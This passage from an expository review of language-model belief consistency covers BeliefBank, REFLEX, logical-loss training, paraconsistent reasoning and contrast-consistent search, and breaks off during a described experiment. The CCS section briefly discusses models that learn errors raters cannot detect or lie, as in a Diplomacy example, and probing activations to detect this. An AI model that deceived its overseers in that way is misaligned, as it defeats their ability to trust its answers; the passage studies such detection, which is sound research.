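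The rise in consistency is expected, because the solver minimises violations of the same rules that the score counts. The rise in accuracy is more surprising, but part of it comes from how the researchers made the answer key. They labelled by hand only the facts that no other fact in the rule graph implied, and derived the other labels by applying the rules. The key therefore agrees with the rules, so a system that enforces them will tend to move towards the key, even where a rule has an exception in the real world.

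The model's errors also suited this kind of repair. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. The solver can satisfy a mutual-exclusion rule only by labelling a sentence false, which is the right correction for a model that answers yes too often. Kassner and colleagues did not compare the solver with a simpler fix, such as requiring more confidence before counting an answer as yes, so we don't know how much of the gain came from reasoning about the rules.

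The researchers describe the system as working without training data. They did not train the model for this task, but they chose the rule weights by searching for the values that gave the best F1 on 1,072 labelled facts about seven other entities.

### How a rat became a cat

The solver sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, and the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". The bank also contained beliefs such as "rats catch mice" and "rats have tails", and several rules treated these as weak evidence for being a cat.

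The dataset contains weak rules that run backwards, from a feature to the things that have it. One of them states that if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or a cat, or one of the other animals listed with tails. Rules of this kind can add up. Suppose that the model is 0.9 confident that a rat is not a cat, and that calling it a cat would also break a strong rule of weight 1.0, because a rat is not a feline. Changing the label then costs 1.9. If five backward rules of weight 0.4 favour "cat", keeping the correct label costs 2.0, and the solver makes the change. (These numbers are also invented.)

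Someone who knows that rats are not cats would not reconsider after hearing that rats have tails, or even after hearing many similar facts. The solver adds the penalties as if each rule were separate evidence, although many of these features occur together in most small mammals.

Kassner and colleagues added the backward rules partly to discourage the solver from labelling everything false. However, a bank in which every sentence is false breaks none of the rules, because each rule applies only when its premise is true. The main protection against this outcome is the penalty for overriding the model's answers.

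### Negation consistency by definition

BeliefBank cannot contain both a belief in p and a belief in not-p, because it gives each sentence exactly one label. In a footnote, Kassner and colleagues define the label F as belief in the negation, so the entry ("a poodle is a bird", F, 0.9) means that the system believes that a poodle is not a bird. The bank therefore satisfies axiom D for every sentence and its negation before the solver runs.

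Macaw alone has no guarantee of negation consistency. It might answer yes to both "Is a swallow a fish?" and "Is it false that a swallow is a fish?", but the experiment didn't include the second question. Macaw's 72.5% therefore measures only how well its answers fit the constraints, not whether they are consistent under negation.

The labels also impose negation completeness. Every sentence in the bank is labeled either true or false, so the system cannot suspend judgment. A low weight can record doubt, but τ does not depend on the weights.

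Like the viper test, the score doesn't fully test axiom K, because the researchers supplied the rules without checking whether the model accepted them.

### REFLEX: a belief graph made by the model

Two years later, *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), by a team with several of the same members, addressed both gaps. Their system, REFLEX, adds a "rational layer" to the model and has the model supply the rules itself. They used Entailer, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters that could already generate and check explanations.

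REFLEX answers multiple-choice questions. For the question of which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider, it works as follows:

1. It turns each option into a sentence, such as "giraffes give live birth".
2. It has the model generate premises that would support the sentence, such as "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".
3. It asks the model whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the sentence, and records the model's confidence in both.
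4. It writes out the negation of each sentence and asks the model about that separately.
5. It repeats these steps for the new sentences, down to a fixed depth.

The result is a belief graph, a network of sentences and the rules that connect them. The graph for an average question has more than 350 sentences. One kind of rule connects each sentence to its negation and penalises the system unless it labels exactly one of them true. Another requires the system to choose at least one of the answer options and penalises it for choosing more than one. A MaxSAT solver then finds the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty, as in BeliefBank.

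Entailer answered yes to both options, with higher confidence for spiders. But it also answered yes to the statement that spiders do not give live birth. After the solver resolved this contradiction, REFLEX selected the giraffe.

Another case violates K in the strict sense. The model accepted that heating ice makes it melt, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two premises imply that heating ice will leave a puddle, but it rejected the conclusion when asked about it directly. The solver changed the conclusion to true, which gave the right answer.

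The solver can also leave a rule broken if that gives the lowest total penalty, and REFLEX then deletes the rule from the graph. This is a legitimate way to restore closure, but it means the final graph is fully consistent partly because REFLEX removed the rules the solver left broken.

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of questions that mostly call for reasoning about science and everyday facts.

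| Dataset | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

REFLEX raised consistency by about 8 to 11 points but hardly changed accuracy. This supports the suspicion that much of BeliefBank's gain in accuracy came from its rules, which people had checked and then used to build the answer key. REFLEX's rules came from the model, and its answer key did not depend on them. The comparison is only suggestive, since the models and questions also differed.

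Consistency on a development set fell from 96.1% to 90.4% when the researchers withheld the rules about negations from the solver, but only to 93.8% when they withheld the rules linking premises to conclusions. So a good part of the repair consisted of resolving contradictions between a sentence and its negation, and BeliefBank excludes such contradictions by definition.

The researchers also examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the model had not generated an important rule. Asked which organ a person cannot survive losing, the system chose "a lung", because the graph had no rule that people can live with one lung. In another 30%, the system failed to correct a false belief. In about 10%, the model had accepted a bad inference. From "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement", it concluded that some people don't mind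 not breathing for an hour.

### Training on the model's own judgments

BeliefBank and REFLEX leave the contradictions in the model and use a separate system to correct its answers. In *Judgment Aggregation, Discursive Dilemma and Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson instead trained a model to stop producing contradictions, starting from a theory of what causes them.

A language model learns from texts by many authors. Even if each author is consistent, a model that adopts the most common view on each sentence can be inconsistent. Social choice theorists call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three authors write about a bridge and a bus.

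| | The bridge is closed | If the bridge is closed, the bus is late | The bus is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Author 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, which violates K. To test whether language models behave like this, Betz and Richardson simulated a society of authors with known, consistent beliefs and trained models on their texts. The models' judgments roughly followed how often the authors had asserted each sentence and were inconsistent in the way the dilemma predicts.

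Their remedy is named after reflective equilibrium, which in philosophy is the state a person reaches by adjusting their general principles and particular judgments until they support each other. They train the model further, in repeated rounds, on material derived from its own judgments. Betz and Richardson found that this reduced the model's logical incoherence and corrected its overall level of confidence. Unlike BeliefBank, the procedure changes the model's parameters, so the model gives the new answers on its own. However, the evidence comes from small artificial worlds in which the researchers knew every author's beliefs, and nobody has that information about the text used to train a commercial model.

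### Training with a logical loss

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) also changed the model, but they used rules from outside it. They trained it to minimize a number, called the loss, which in their method is small when the model's probabilities make it likely that a rule holds.

Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal". Let f be the probability the model gives to "a daffodil is a flower" and m the probability it gives to "a daffodil is mortal". The only way to break the rule is for the first sentence to be true and the second false. If we treat the two as independent, this has a probability of f(1 − m), so the loss is:

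loss = −log(1 − f(1 − m))

With f = 0.9 and m = 0.4, the rule holds with probability 0.46 and the loss is 0.78 (using natural logarithms). Raising m to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09, but lowering f to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.06, so the model could satisfy the rule by answering that a daffodil is not a flower.

Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by adding the known truth value of the first sentence. If it is true, both sentences must be true, and the loss becomes −log(fm). As they acknowledge, this is a form of the ordinary loss for training a model to accept true sentences. The rule is used to derive a fact, which the model then learns. A model trained this way may answer consistently without getting better at drawing conclusions.

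Calanzone and colleagues tested the method on Macaw with the BeliefBank data and compared it with ConCoRD, a 2022 system that repairs answers with a MaxSAT solver. The trained model satisfied 99% of the applicable implications, compared with 91% for ConCoRD, and had an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.91. It also needed no solver when answering. The test entities were different from the training entities, but they suspect that the method worked so well because the facts about both were similar. When they gave a conventionally trained model most of the facts, it did just as well.

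A second experiment, with Llama 2 7B, shows the effect of training that covers one axiom but not another. The table gives the share of applicable implications that the model's answers satisfied, and the share of sentences for which it gave opposite answers to the sentence and its negation.

| Extra training | Implications satisfied | Negations answered consistently |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 34% |
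| On negations only | 14% | 48% |
| On implications only | 99% | 1% |
| On both | 76% | 82% |

The model trained only on implications scored almost perfectly on closure, but it gave a sentence and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. Training on both types of rule gave the best balance, though the model did somewhat worse on implications.

The combined training carried over only partly to other data. The researchers trained the model on general classes such as dogs and boats and tested it on narrower classes within them. Its negation consistency rose from 26% to 42%, but its consistency on reversed implications, where denying a conclusion requires denying its premise, fell from 84% to 59%.

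### Reasoning with the contradictions left in

All the systems so far treat a contradiction as a fault. One reason is that in classical logic a single contradiction implies every sentence, which logicians call explosion. If a swallow is a fish, then either a swallow is a fish or the moon is made of cheese. If a swallow is also not a fish, it follows that the moon is made of cheese. An agent that satisfies K and believes both p and not-p would therefore have to believe every sentence.

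Paraconsistent logics block this step by using weaker rules of inference. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, used one to reason with a model's answers without repairing them. They asked the model in separate prompts whether it could verify each claim and whether it could refute it. They repeated each question and took the majority answer. The table below shows how often three large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) gave each combination of answers for 400 claims based on graduate-level science questions.

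| | Can refute | Cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| Can verify | 30.1% | 21.1% |
| Cannot verify | 37.8% | 11.0% |

In the top-left cell, the model both verified and refuted the same claim. The bottom-right cell is suspended judgment, which BeliefBank cannot represent.

Allen and colleagues had the system give a verdict only when the model's two answers agreed, which happened for about 59% of these claims. Its F1 on those claims was 0.70, compared with 0.63 when they asked the model for true or false on every claim. Some of this improvement is due to leaving out the harder claims. A fairer comparison would also have let the true-or-false method skip the 41% of claims where the model was least sure.

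They argue that the double answers reflect contradictions in what the model has learned, which no rewording of the claim could remove. That seems too strong, because a prompt that asks for a refutation may encourage the model to produce one, just as a prompt that asks for verification may encourage agreement. Differences between model families also suggest this. On a set of short factual questions, GPT models both verified and refuted 59.0% of the claims and almost never suspended judgment, while Claude models did both for 19.6% and suspended judgment on 30.4%. This gap could reflect how readily each family complies with a request as much as what it has learned.

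To demonstrate the method, Allen and colleagues wrote a small database about the safety of medicines and deliberately included false rules, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive". A reasoning program applied the rules and derived 712 statements, including that Valium is not addictive, and GPT-4o then checked them. The program found 92 conflicts, kept both sides of each one and continued reasoning. In the cases they describe, the database conflicted with GPT-4o. GPT-4o consistently rejected the claim that Valium is not addictive.

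This example makes a good case for tolerating contradictions. BeliefBank's solver would have had to resolve the contradiction, and if the false rules had enough weight, it would have overridden the model's correct answer, as it did with the rat. Allen and colleagues therefore regard contradictions as "valid epistemic states" and not as "errors requiring repair". But a doctor who asks whether Valium is addictive needs an answer, and the logic only shows which claims are in dispute, leaving the decision to someone else. Its formal guarantees cover only the reasoning, so if the model consistently labels a false claim as true, the program will draw false conclusions from it.

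### Whose beliefs are they?

Once BeliefBank has dropped "a swallow is a fish", the system answers that a swallow is not a fish. But Macaw, asked directly without the added component, will still say that it is. The solver makes the system's answers consistent without changing Macaw.

In both papers, Kassner and colleagues attribute the improved beliefs to the overall system, and in the 2023 paper they explicitly make no claim about how the model reasons internally. This attribution is right on a behavioural definition of belief, such as the one Ward and colleagues used, because it is the combined system that consistently gives the answer.

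BeliefBank's repaired beliefs also partly reflect what the researchers believe about animals and plants, because people checked the rules and labelled facts determined the rules' weights. In one trial, a person also corrected the false beliefs in the bank after the first batch, about six on average. The final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points, beyond the effect of the corrected beliefs themselves.

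There is more reason to think that REFLEX describes the model, because the model generated the rules and answered that it accepted them. But it is hard to say that the model was committed to the beliefs in the repaired graph all along, in the way that an agent in awareness logic has implicit beliefs it has not thought about. An agent's implicit beliefs follow from its explicit ones, whereas the solver has to reject some of the model's explicit beliefs to reach a consistent set. Which ones it rejects depends on nine settings that the researchers tuned, and different settings could produce a different consistent set from the same answers.

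The feedback mechanism is an intermediate case, because the model itself gives the improved answer but only while the reminder is in its prompt. After training with a logical loss, the model gives the improved answers unaided, so they are more its own than the solver's corrections are. But the training has given the model new beliefs, so these answers don't show what it believed before. Calanzone and colleagues also warn that this training is sensitive to the prompt's format, and an answer that changes with the format is weak evidence of a belief.

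Kassner and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the model could be trained further on the repaired beliefs. Researchers could then remove the added component and ask the model about reworded versions of the repaired sentences and about other sentences that follow from them. If the repairs persisted and extended to these new sentences, it would be reasonable to attribute the repaired beliefs to the model itself.

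## Contrast-consistent search

In the experiments described so far, researchers took a model's beliefs from its answers and then checked them against the axioms. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) instead uses negation consistency to find the beliefs, by searching the model's activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

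### Why look past the model's answers

Burns and colleagues worried that the usual ways of training a language model do not reward truth as such. A model that learns to imitate human writing also learns common misconceptions. A model rewarded for answers that human raters prefer may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect. Making the model larger would not solve this, because the problem is what the training rewards. They give the example of an AI that learns to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players have reasons to lie to each other. Its messages would be a poor guide to its beliefs about the game, but its activations might still differ between lies and honest statements.

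Researchers usually read activations with a supervised probe, which is trained on sentences that people have labelled true or false. But people cannot label sentences when they don't know the answers, which is when a readout of the model's beliefs would be most useful. The probe also picks up the labellers' mistakes. If they share a misconception, it learns to detect sentences that agree with that misconception.

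Burns and colleagues therefore wanted a readout that uses neither labels nor the model's own answers, so they used the logical structure of truth. For example, "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to "Are cats mammals?", whichever is correct. They assumed that few other features inside a language model have this structure, so that a direction with it is probably a truth direction. Critics have since challenged this assumption with proofs and experiments.

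### From a question to a probability

The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions without their answers. For each question, the researchers write a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run the two texts through the model separately and record the activation at each text's last token, usually from the last layer. They do not change the model or use any text it generates.

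The two activations in a pair differ for at least two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. The difference in the final word is easier to detect. A probe that outputs 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text would satisfy negation consistency perfectly, but its output wouldn't indicate which text is true.

To remove the effect of the word, the researchers average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract this mean from each activation. They do the same for the "No" texts with their own mean. The table below shows the effect on one number in the activation, using invented values.

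| Text | Before | After subtracting the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | 0 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | 4 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | 2 | 1 |

Before the subtraction, the number is higher for both "Yes" texts than for either "No" text. Afterwards, it is positive for the true texts and negative for the false ones.

Subtracting the mean only works if the questions have a mix of answers. If "yes" were right every time, the mean of the "Yes" texts would include the effect of being true, and subtracting it would remove that effect too. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was right about equally often. They needed labels to do this, although the probe never received any.

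The probe multiplies each number in the adjusted activation by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get z. It converts z into a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A z of 0 becomes 0.5, a large positive z comes close to 1, and a large negative z comes close to 0. The weights define a direction in activation space. In the example above, a weight of 3 and a constant of 0 would give about 0.95 for both true texts and 0.05 for both false ones.

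The researchers start with random probe weights and adjust them in small steps to reduce a loss. They do this ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

### The two-part loss

Let y be the probe's output for the "Yes" text and n its output for the "No" text. The loss for one pair is:

loss = (y + n − 1)² + min(y, n)²

The consistency term, (y + n − 1)², is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The confidence term, min(y, n)², is the square of the smaller output, so it is close to zero when at least one output is close to zero. CCS minimises the average loss over all the pairs.

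| y | n | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the consistency term alone, a probe whose weights are all zero would score perfectly, because it would output 0.5 for every text. The confidence term alone would give a perfect score to a probe that outputs 0 for every text. The combined loss is close to zero only if one output in a pair is near 1 and the other is near 0.

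Roger (2023) points out in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that a probe with no information, which gives every text the same value, does best with 0.4 rather than 0.5, for a loss of 0.2. An output of 0.4 breaks the sum rule slightly but makes the confidence term smaller.

After training, the probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "yes", y and 1 − n, and CCS averages them. If y = 0.9 and n = 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. This is above 0.5, so CCS answers "yes".

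### Which side is true?

The loss does not depend on whether the true or the false text gets the higher output. If we swap the outputs 0.99 and 0.01, they still add up to 1 and the smaller one is still 0.01, so the loss is still 0.0001. Reversing the signs of all the weights and the constant produces this swap for any pair whose outputs add up to 1. In the example with cats, a weight of −3 has the same loss as a weight of 3, but the probe then outputs 0.95 for the false texts. The search may therefore end with a probe that detects true sentences or one that detects false ones.

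Burns and colleagues handled this by scoring each probe's answers to the test questions both as given and reversed, then keeping the higher accuracy. A probe that got 30% right would therefore count as 70% accurate. This uses the labels only to choose between the two readings, but no probe can then score below 50%, and a useless probe will usually score somewhat above it. Roger found that random, untrained probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets when scored this way.

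In an appendix, Burns and colleagues also describe a way to choose the reading without labels, though they report no test of it. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" into different groups. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false sentence. The researcher can run the combined sentence through the model, and the group the probe puts it in is the false one.

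Conjunction can show which of the probe's two outputs means "true" because, unlike negation, it does not treat truth and falsehood alike. If we swap "true" and "false" everywhere, the rule for "not" stays the same, but the rule for "and" becomes the rule for "or". But the method would depend on the model representing the truth of combined sentences correctly.

### The loss in doxastic terms

If we read y and n as credences in a statement and its negation, the consistency term penalizes violations of the sum rule, y + n = 1, which is stricter than axiom D. The confidence term also pushes the probe towards negation completeness, which means believing either the statement or its negation in every case. Doxastic logic does not require this.

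Burns and colleagues describe the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, which states that every statement is either true or false. But the term depends on how sure the probe is, and the law doesn't require anyone to be sure. Someone can accept that there either is or isn't a dog in the yard and still have no belief about which. In KD45, every agent satisfies B(p ∨ ¬p), where ∨ means "or", but many do not satisfy Bp ∨ B¬p. Credences of 0.5 in p and 0.5 in ¬p are also compatible with the law, since they give p ∨ ¬p a probability of 1.

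The loss can therefore be lower for a guess than for justified doubt. Zoe, who cannot tell whether there is a silent dog in her yard, would have a loss of 0.25 if she gave "yes" and "no" credences of 0.5 each. If she picked an answer at random and became certain of it, her loss would fall to 0. A forecaster who correctly gives rain a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09, even though her credences obey the laws of probability. Burns and colleagues limit the method to questions with well-defined answers, but a model may have no opinion on some of these questions.

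Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a related problem in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* by mixing solutions to maths problems with contested political claims, which should get intermediate scores. The methods they compared, including CCS, were often at least as confident about the political claims as about the maths. CCS's confidence term can't be the only reason, because a prompt-based method without such a term also treated the political claims as settled.

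The confidence term also seems to do more of the work than the sum rule. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama 2 7B with each term removed in turn, using five datasets on which CCS performs well. The full method got between 87% and 100% of the answers right. With only the confidence term, accuracy was between 81% and 100%, but with only the consistency term it was between 60% and 70%. (They used a version of the confidence term that also rewards outputs close to 1, and their probe had no constant, so it could not simply reject every text.)

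When Schouten and Bloem prevented the probe from satisfying the consistency term by outputting exactly 0.5 for every text, accuracy hardly improved. They attribute this to the many directions along which activations barely vary. A probe that uses one of these directions gives outputs close to 0.5 for every text, so the outputs for each pair add up to about 1 whatever the sentences mean. The confidence term favours directions with more variation, and one of those often tracks truth because the two texts in a contrast pair always differ in truth. A probe can nearly satisfy negation consistency without tracking truth, much as a model that affirms nothing satisfies axiom D, so negation consistency is weak evidence by itself.

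### Are the outputs credences?

High accuracy does not show that a probe obeys the sum rule, because the averaged estimate is above 0.5 whenever y is greater than n, even if y and n are far from summing to 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? No". It assigns high probability to both a statement and its negation, but CCS averages 0.95 and 1 − 0.9 to get 0.525 and correctly answers "yes". The averaging step makes the final answers consistent by construction, as BeliefBank does by storing one label per sentence.

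Such clashes are common in practice. Roger found that on new questions the probes often accepted both texts in a pair or rejected both. Their loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. The answers were still mostly right because the probes were usually more confident in the right direction than in the wrong one.

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) go further and suggest that researchers stop treating the outputs as probabilities. On one dataset, they compared two probes on different parts of the same model. The probe with the more confident outputs got 52% of the answers right, while the other, whose outputs clustered around 0.5, got 98% right. If the outputs were credences, we would expect the confident probe to be right more often.

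### Pairs that are not negations

Many of the contrast pairs in the original experiment do not consist of a statement and its negation. For a film review, one text ends with the label "positive" and the other with "negative". A lukewarm review might be neither, so the labels are contraries, not contradictories. Burns and colleagues note that the method only needs two answers that exclude each other, but the consistency term also requires one of them to be right. A good probe might give a lukewarm review 0.1 for each label, which would produce a loss of 0.65, compared with 0.25 for a probe that gives each label 0.5.

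The researchers avoided this problem by choosing the options so that one was always correct. For DBpedia, a dataset with 14 topic categories, they paired the correct category with a random incorrect one, which required labels. If they had drawn two categories at random, only one pair in seven would have contained the correct one. Genuine yes-or-no questions do not have this problem, because "no" is correct whenever "yes" is not.

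### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Two datasets involve judging the sentiment of reviews, two the topic of a text, two whether one text supports or answers another, and two how a story or event continues. The other two contain general yes-or-no questions and problems of physical common sense. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They also worded each task in about nine ways.

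"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compares CCS with two other readouts. The zero-shot readout is the model's own answer, meaning whichever of the two options it assigns the higher probability. The cut-off is set so that each option wins half the time, which corrects for a general preference for one word. The supervised probe is trained on the correct labels and serves as an upper limit.

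| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The mean leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T0's own answers were 90.5% accurate, compared with 77.6% for CCS. All six models date from 2019 to 2021 and are far weaker than current ones.

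CCS was thus 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and it closed about a quarter of the gap to the supervised probe. More than half of the gain came from T5. The scoring also favored CCS, since the researchers chose the better of its two readings on the test set. Still, it was surprising that a method with no labels for individual questions could compete with the models' answers. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

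A simpler method did almost as well as CCS. For each contrast pair, Burns and colleagues subtracted one activation from the other, then found the direction along which these differences varied most. This direction gave a mean accuracy of 70.1%, even though the method has no loss enforcing the sum rule. This suggests that much of CCS's success comes from the contrast pairs themselves. Fry and colleagues reached the same conclusion after trying several other losses.

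### When the answers are misleading

Burns and colleagues wanted to find what a model has represented even when its answers are wrong. To test whether they could, they put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and that the square root of "banana" is 42. They hoped the model would imitate these answers and get the next question wrong.

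With this prefix, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore still contained information that the model's answers no longer reflected.

It is less clear that UnifiedQA "knew better" and gave a false answer. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models, and GPT-J's own answers improved slightly. Burns and colleagues also report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual text may simply have disrupted UnifiedQA's output. On the film reviews, its most probable outputs after the prefix were often irrelevant to sentiment, and many were numbers.

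The result also depends on where the probe reads the activations. The figures above come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question. With activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, the prefix reduced the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as in the model's own answers.

A further experiment gives better evidence that CCS does more than recover the model's output. The researchers used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in hidden words. They placed the label in the middle of the text with no word hidden, so the model's outputs should reveal little. CCS correctly classified 93.7% of a set of Amazon reviews, while the researchers could reach only 71.6% using the outputs. However, none of these experiments tests CCS on a model that is lying, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge.

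### Transfer, and the weak result on GPT-J

A probe could do well on film reviews by detecting sentiment rather than truth, so Burns and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews, which were labelled "positive" and "negative", averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly more than probes trained separately on each dataset did. A single probe trained on all the datasets reached 71.5%. The probes therefore can't depend only on particular label words or on one subject.

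This test has a weakness if the researchers chose the better reading separately for each test dataset, as their general procedure suggests. A probe could then count as transferring even if it gave high values to true texts in one dataset and to false texts in another. If the probe had found a real truth direction, high values should mean the same thing in every dataset.

GPT-J is the most relevant of the six models today because, like the models behind current chatbots, it reads text from left to right and learned to predict the next token. It also gave one of the weakest results. CCS got 61.7% of its answers right, while a supervised probe on the same activations got 78.1%. The activations therefore contained much of the information in a form that a simple probe could use, but CCS failed to find it. Fry and colleagues got a similar result with the related model GPT-Neo, on which CCS reached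 55.1% and random probes reached 56.0%.

Roger also found that adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer sharply reduced the accuracy of CCS at GPT-J's last layer, though a supervised probe still did well. CCS was more reliable eight layers earlier. He suggests that the last layer mainly holds what the model needs to predict the next token, which depends on the answer's truth only if the text stops right after the answer.

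Researchers still use CCS as a point of comparison. Canavan and colleagues ran it on two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and found that none of the methods they tried, including CCS, was reliable across their three kinds of test.

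## Why features other than truth pass the contrast-consistent test

CCS relies on the assumption that few features inside a language model behave like truth, taking opposite values for a statement and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues disputed this assumption in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), using two theorems and five experiments. The theorems show that the CCS loss does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no feature. In some of the experiments, CCS found a feature that tracked a random word or a fictional character's opinion instead of the right answer.

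### Any yes-or-no feature can have a perfect loss

Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could assign 1 to questions whose correct answer is "yes", but it could also assign 1 to questions that begin with "Is". By Theorem 1, for every such h there is a probe that has the lowest possible CCS loss and whose answers match h.

The proof constructs the probe. For each question, it outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text.

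1. The consistency term is (h + (1 − h) − 1)², which is 0.
2. The confidence term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h. Since h is either 0 or 1, the smaller one is 0.
3. Neither term can be negative, so a total of 0 is the lowest possible loss.
4. CCS takes its answer from the average of the "Yes" output and 1 minus the "No" output. Both are equal to h, so the average is h.

In the following example, h is 1 if the question begins with "Is" and 0 if it begins with "Are".

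| Question | Correct answer | h | Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | Loss | CCS answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in Italy? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Madrid in Spain? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are swallows fish? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

This probe gets half the answers wrong, but its loss is 0. All 16 ways to assign 1 or 0 to the four questions have a loss of 0, and only one matches the correct answers. A loss of 0 requires only that the probe accept exactly one text in each pair. If the questions are logically unrelated, every way of choosing one text per pair does this.

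To get a loss of 0, the probe in the example must combine the first word with the last, giving 1 to "Is ... Yes" and "Are ... No" and 0 to the other two combinations. If it only detected the word "Is", it would give 1 to both texts of an "Is" question and 0 to both texts of an "Are" question, and its loss would be 2 on the first question and 1 on the second. The truth of "Are cats mammals? Yes" similarly depends on both the question and the last word.

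### Reversing answers without changing the loss

A real probe's outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so its loss is never exactly 0. Theorem 2 covers this case. For any probe and any yes-or-no feature g, there is a second probe with the same loss whose answers match g on every question. The second probe keeps both of the first probe's outputs where the first probe's answer agrees with g, and replaces each output with 1 minus that output where it disagrees.

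This holds only for a corrected version of the loss. Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair, and reversing them gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases, but the original confidence term, the square of the smaller output, falls from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason why lower outputs should give a lower loss, so they replaced the confidence term with the square of the smallest of four numbers: the two outputs and 1 minus each output. In the example, the smallest number is 0.1 before and after the reversal, so the total loss stays at 0.02. They used this symmetric loss in all their experiments.

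Both theorems show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. Training may not find them, and a linear probe may not be able to express them, because it can detect a feature only if the model's activations vary with that feature along some direction. Burns and colleagues' assumption was about the features that models actually represent, so the theorems don't refute it by themselves, but they do show that the loss gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth. Which feature training finds must depend on other things, such as the prompt, the model and the optimisation method, and only experiments can show whether these favour truth.

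### "Banana" and "Shed"

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and, like current chatbots, processes text from left to right. T5-11B is one of the models from the original CCS paper, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it trained further to follow instructions. Farquhar and colleagues trained each probe 50 times from different random starting points, called seeds, and reported all 50 results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the probe with the lowest loss.

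They also tested two simpler unsupervised methods. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Burns and colleagues had used, finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. K-means sorts those differences into two clusters.

The first experiment used film reviews, with "positive" or "negative" as the final label. The researchers added the word "Banana" after the label for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a pair got the same word.

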